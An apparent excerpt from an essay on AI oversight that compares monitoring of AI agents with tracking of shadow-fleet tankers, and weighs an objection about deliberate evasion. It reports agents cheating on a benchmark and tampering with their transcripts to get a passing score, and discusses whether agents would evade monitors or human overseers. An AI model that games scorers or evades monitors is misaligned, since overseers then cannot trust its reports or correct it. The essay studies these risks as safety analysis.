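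A sceptic could object that the comparison assumes the target is deliberately evading the monitor. Sanctioned tankers hide for money, and a court has convicted at least one shadow-fleet captain. Deliberate evasion is rarely established for AI systems in everyday use. In five months of real use, OpenAI's monitor raised no alerts at its highest severity level, which is reserved for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who thinks the agent simply cheated rather than went rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

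Woodward is probably right about the motive, but a monitor can fail without a malicious target. Most tanker crews bear no malice toward the coast guard either. They avoid detection because it helps them deliver the oil. OpenAI's agents wanted a passing score, and at least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts to get one. These agents stated that purpose plainly in their reasoning, which is better evidence of intent than investigators usually have for a gap in AIS.

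The evidence for this reply is limited. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a person, and it is unclear whether they would try to fool human overseers too. They were also working in unusual conditions, with safeguards off and many tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 22 percent accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. AISI likewise cautions that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and cannot be certain when its agent understood that its actions were real.

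The maritime record therefore cannot show how common evasion by AI systems is or will become. The objection also affects some of the five findings more than others. A network alarm and a team ready to stop a test are useful even when an agent has merely misunderstood its task, so the case for them does not depend on the agent's intent. Unpredictable checks are worth the extra trouble mainly if agents adapt to predictable ones, and nobody has yet measured whether AI systems do.
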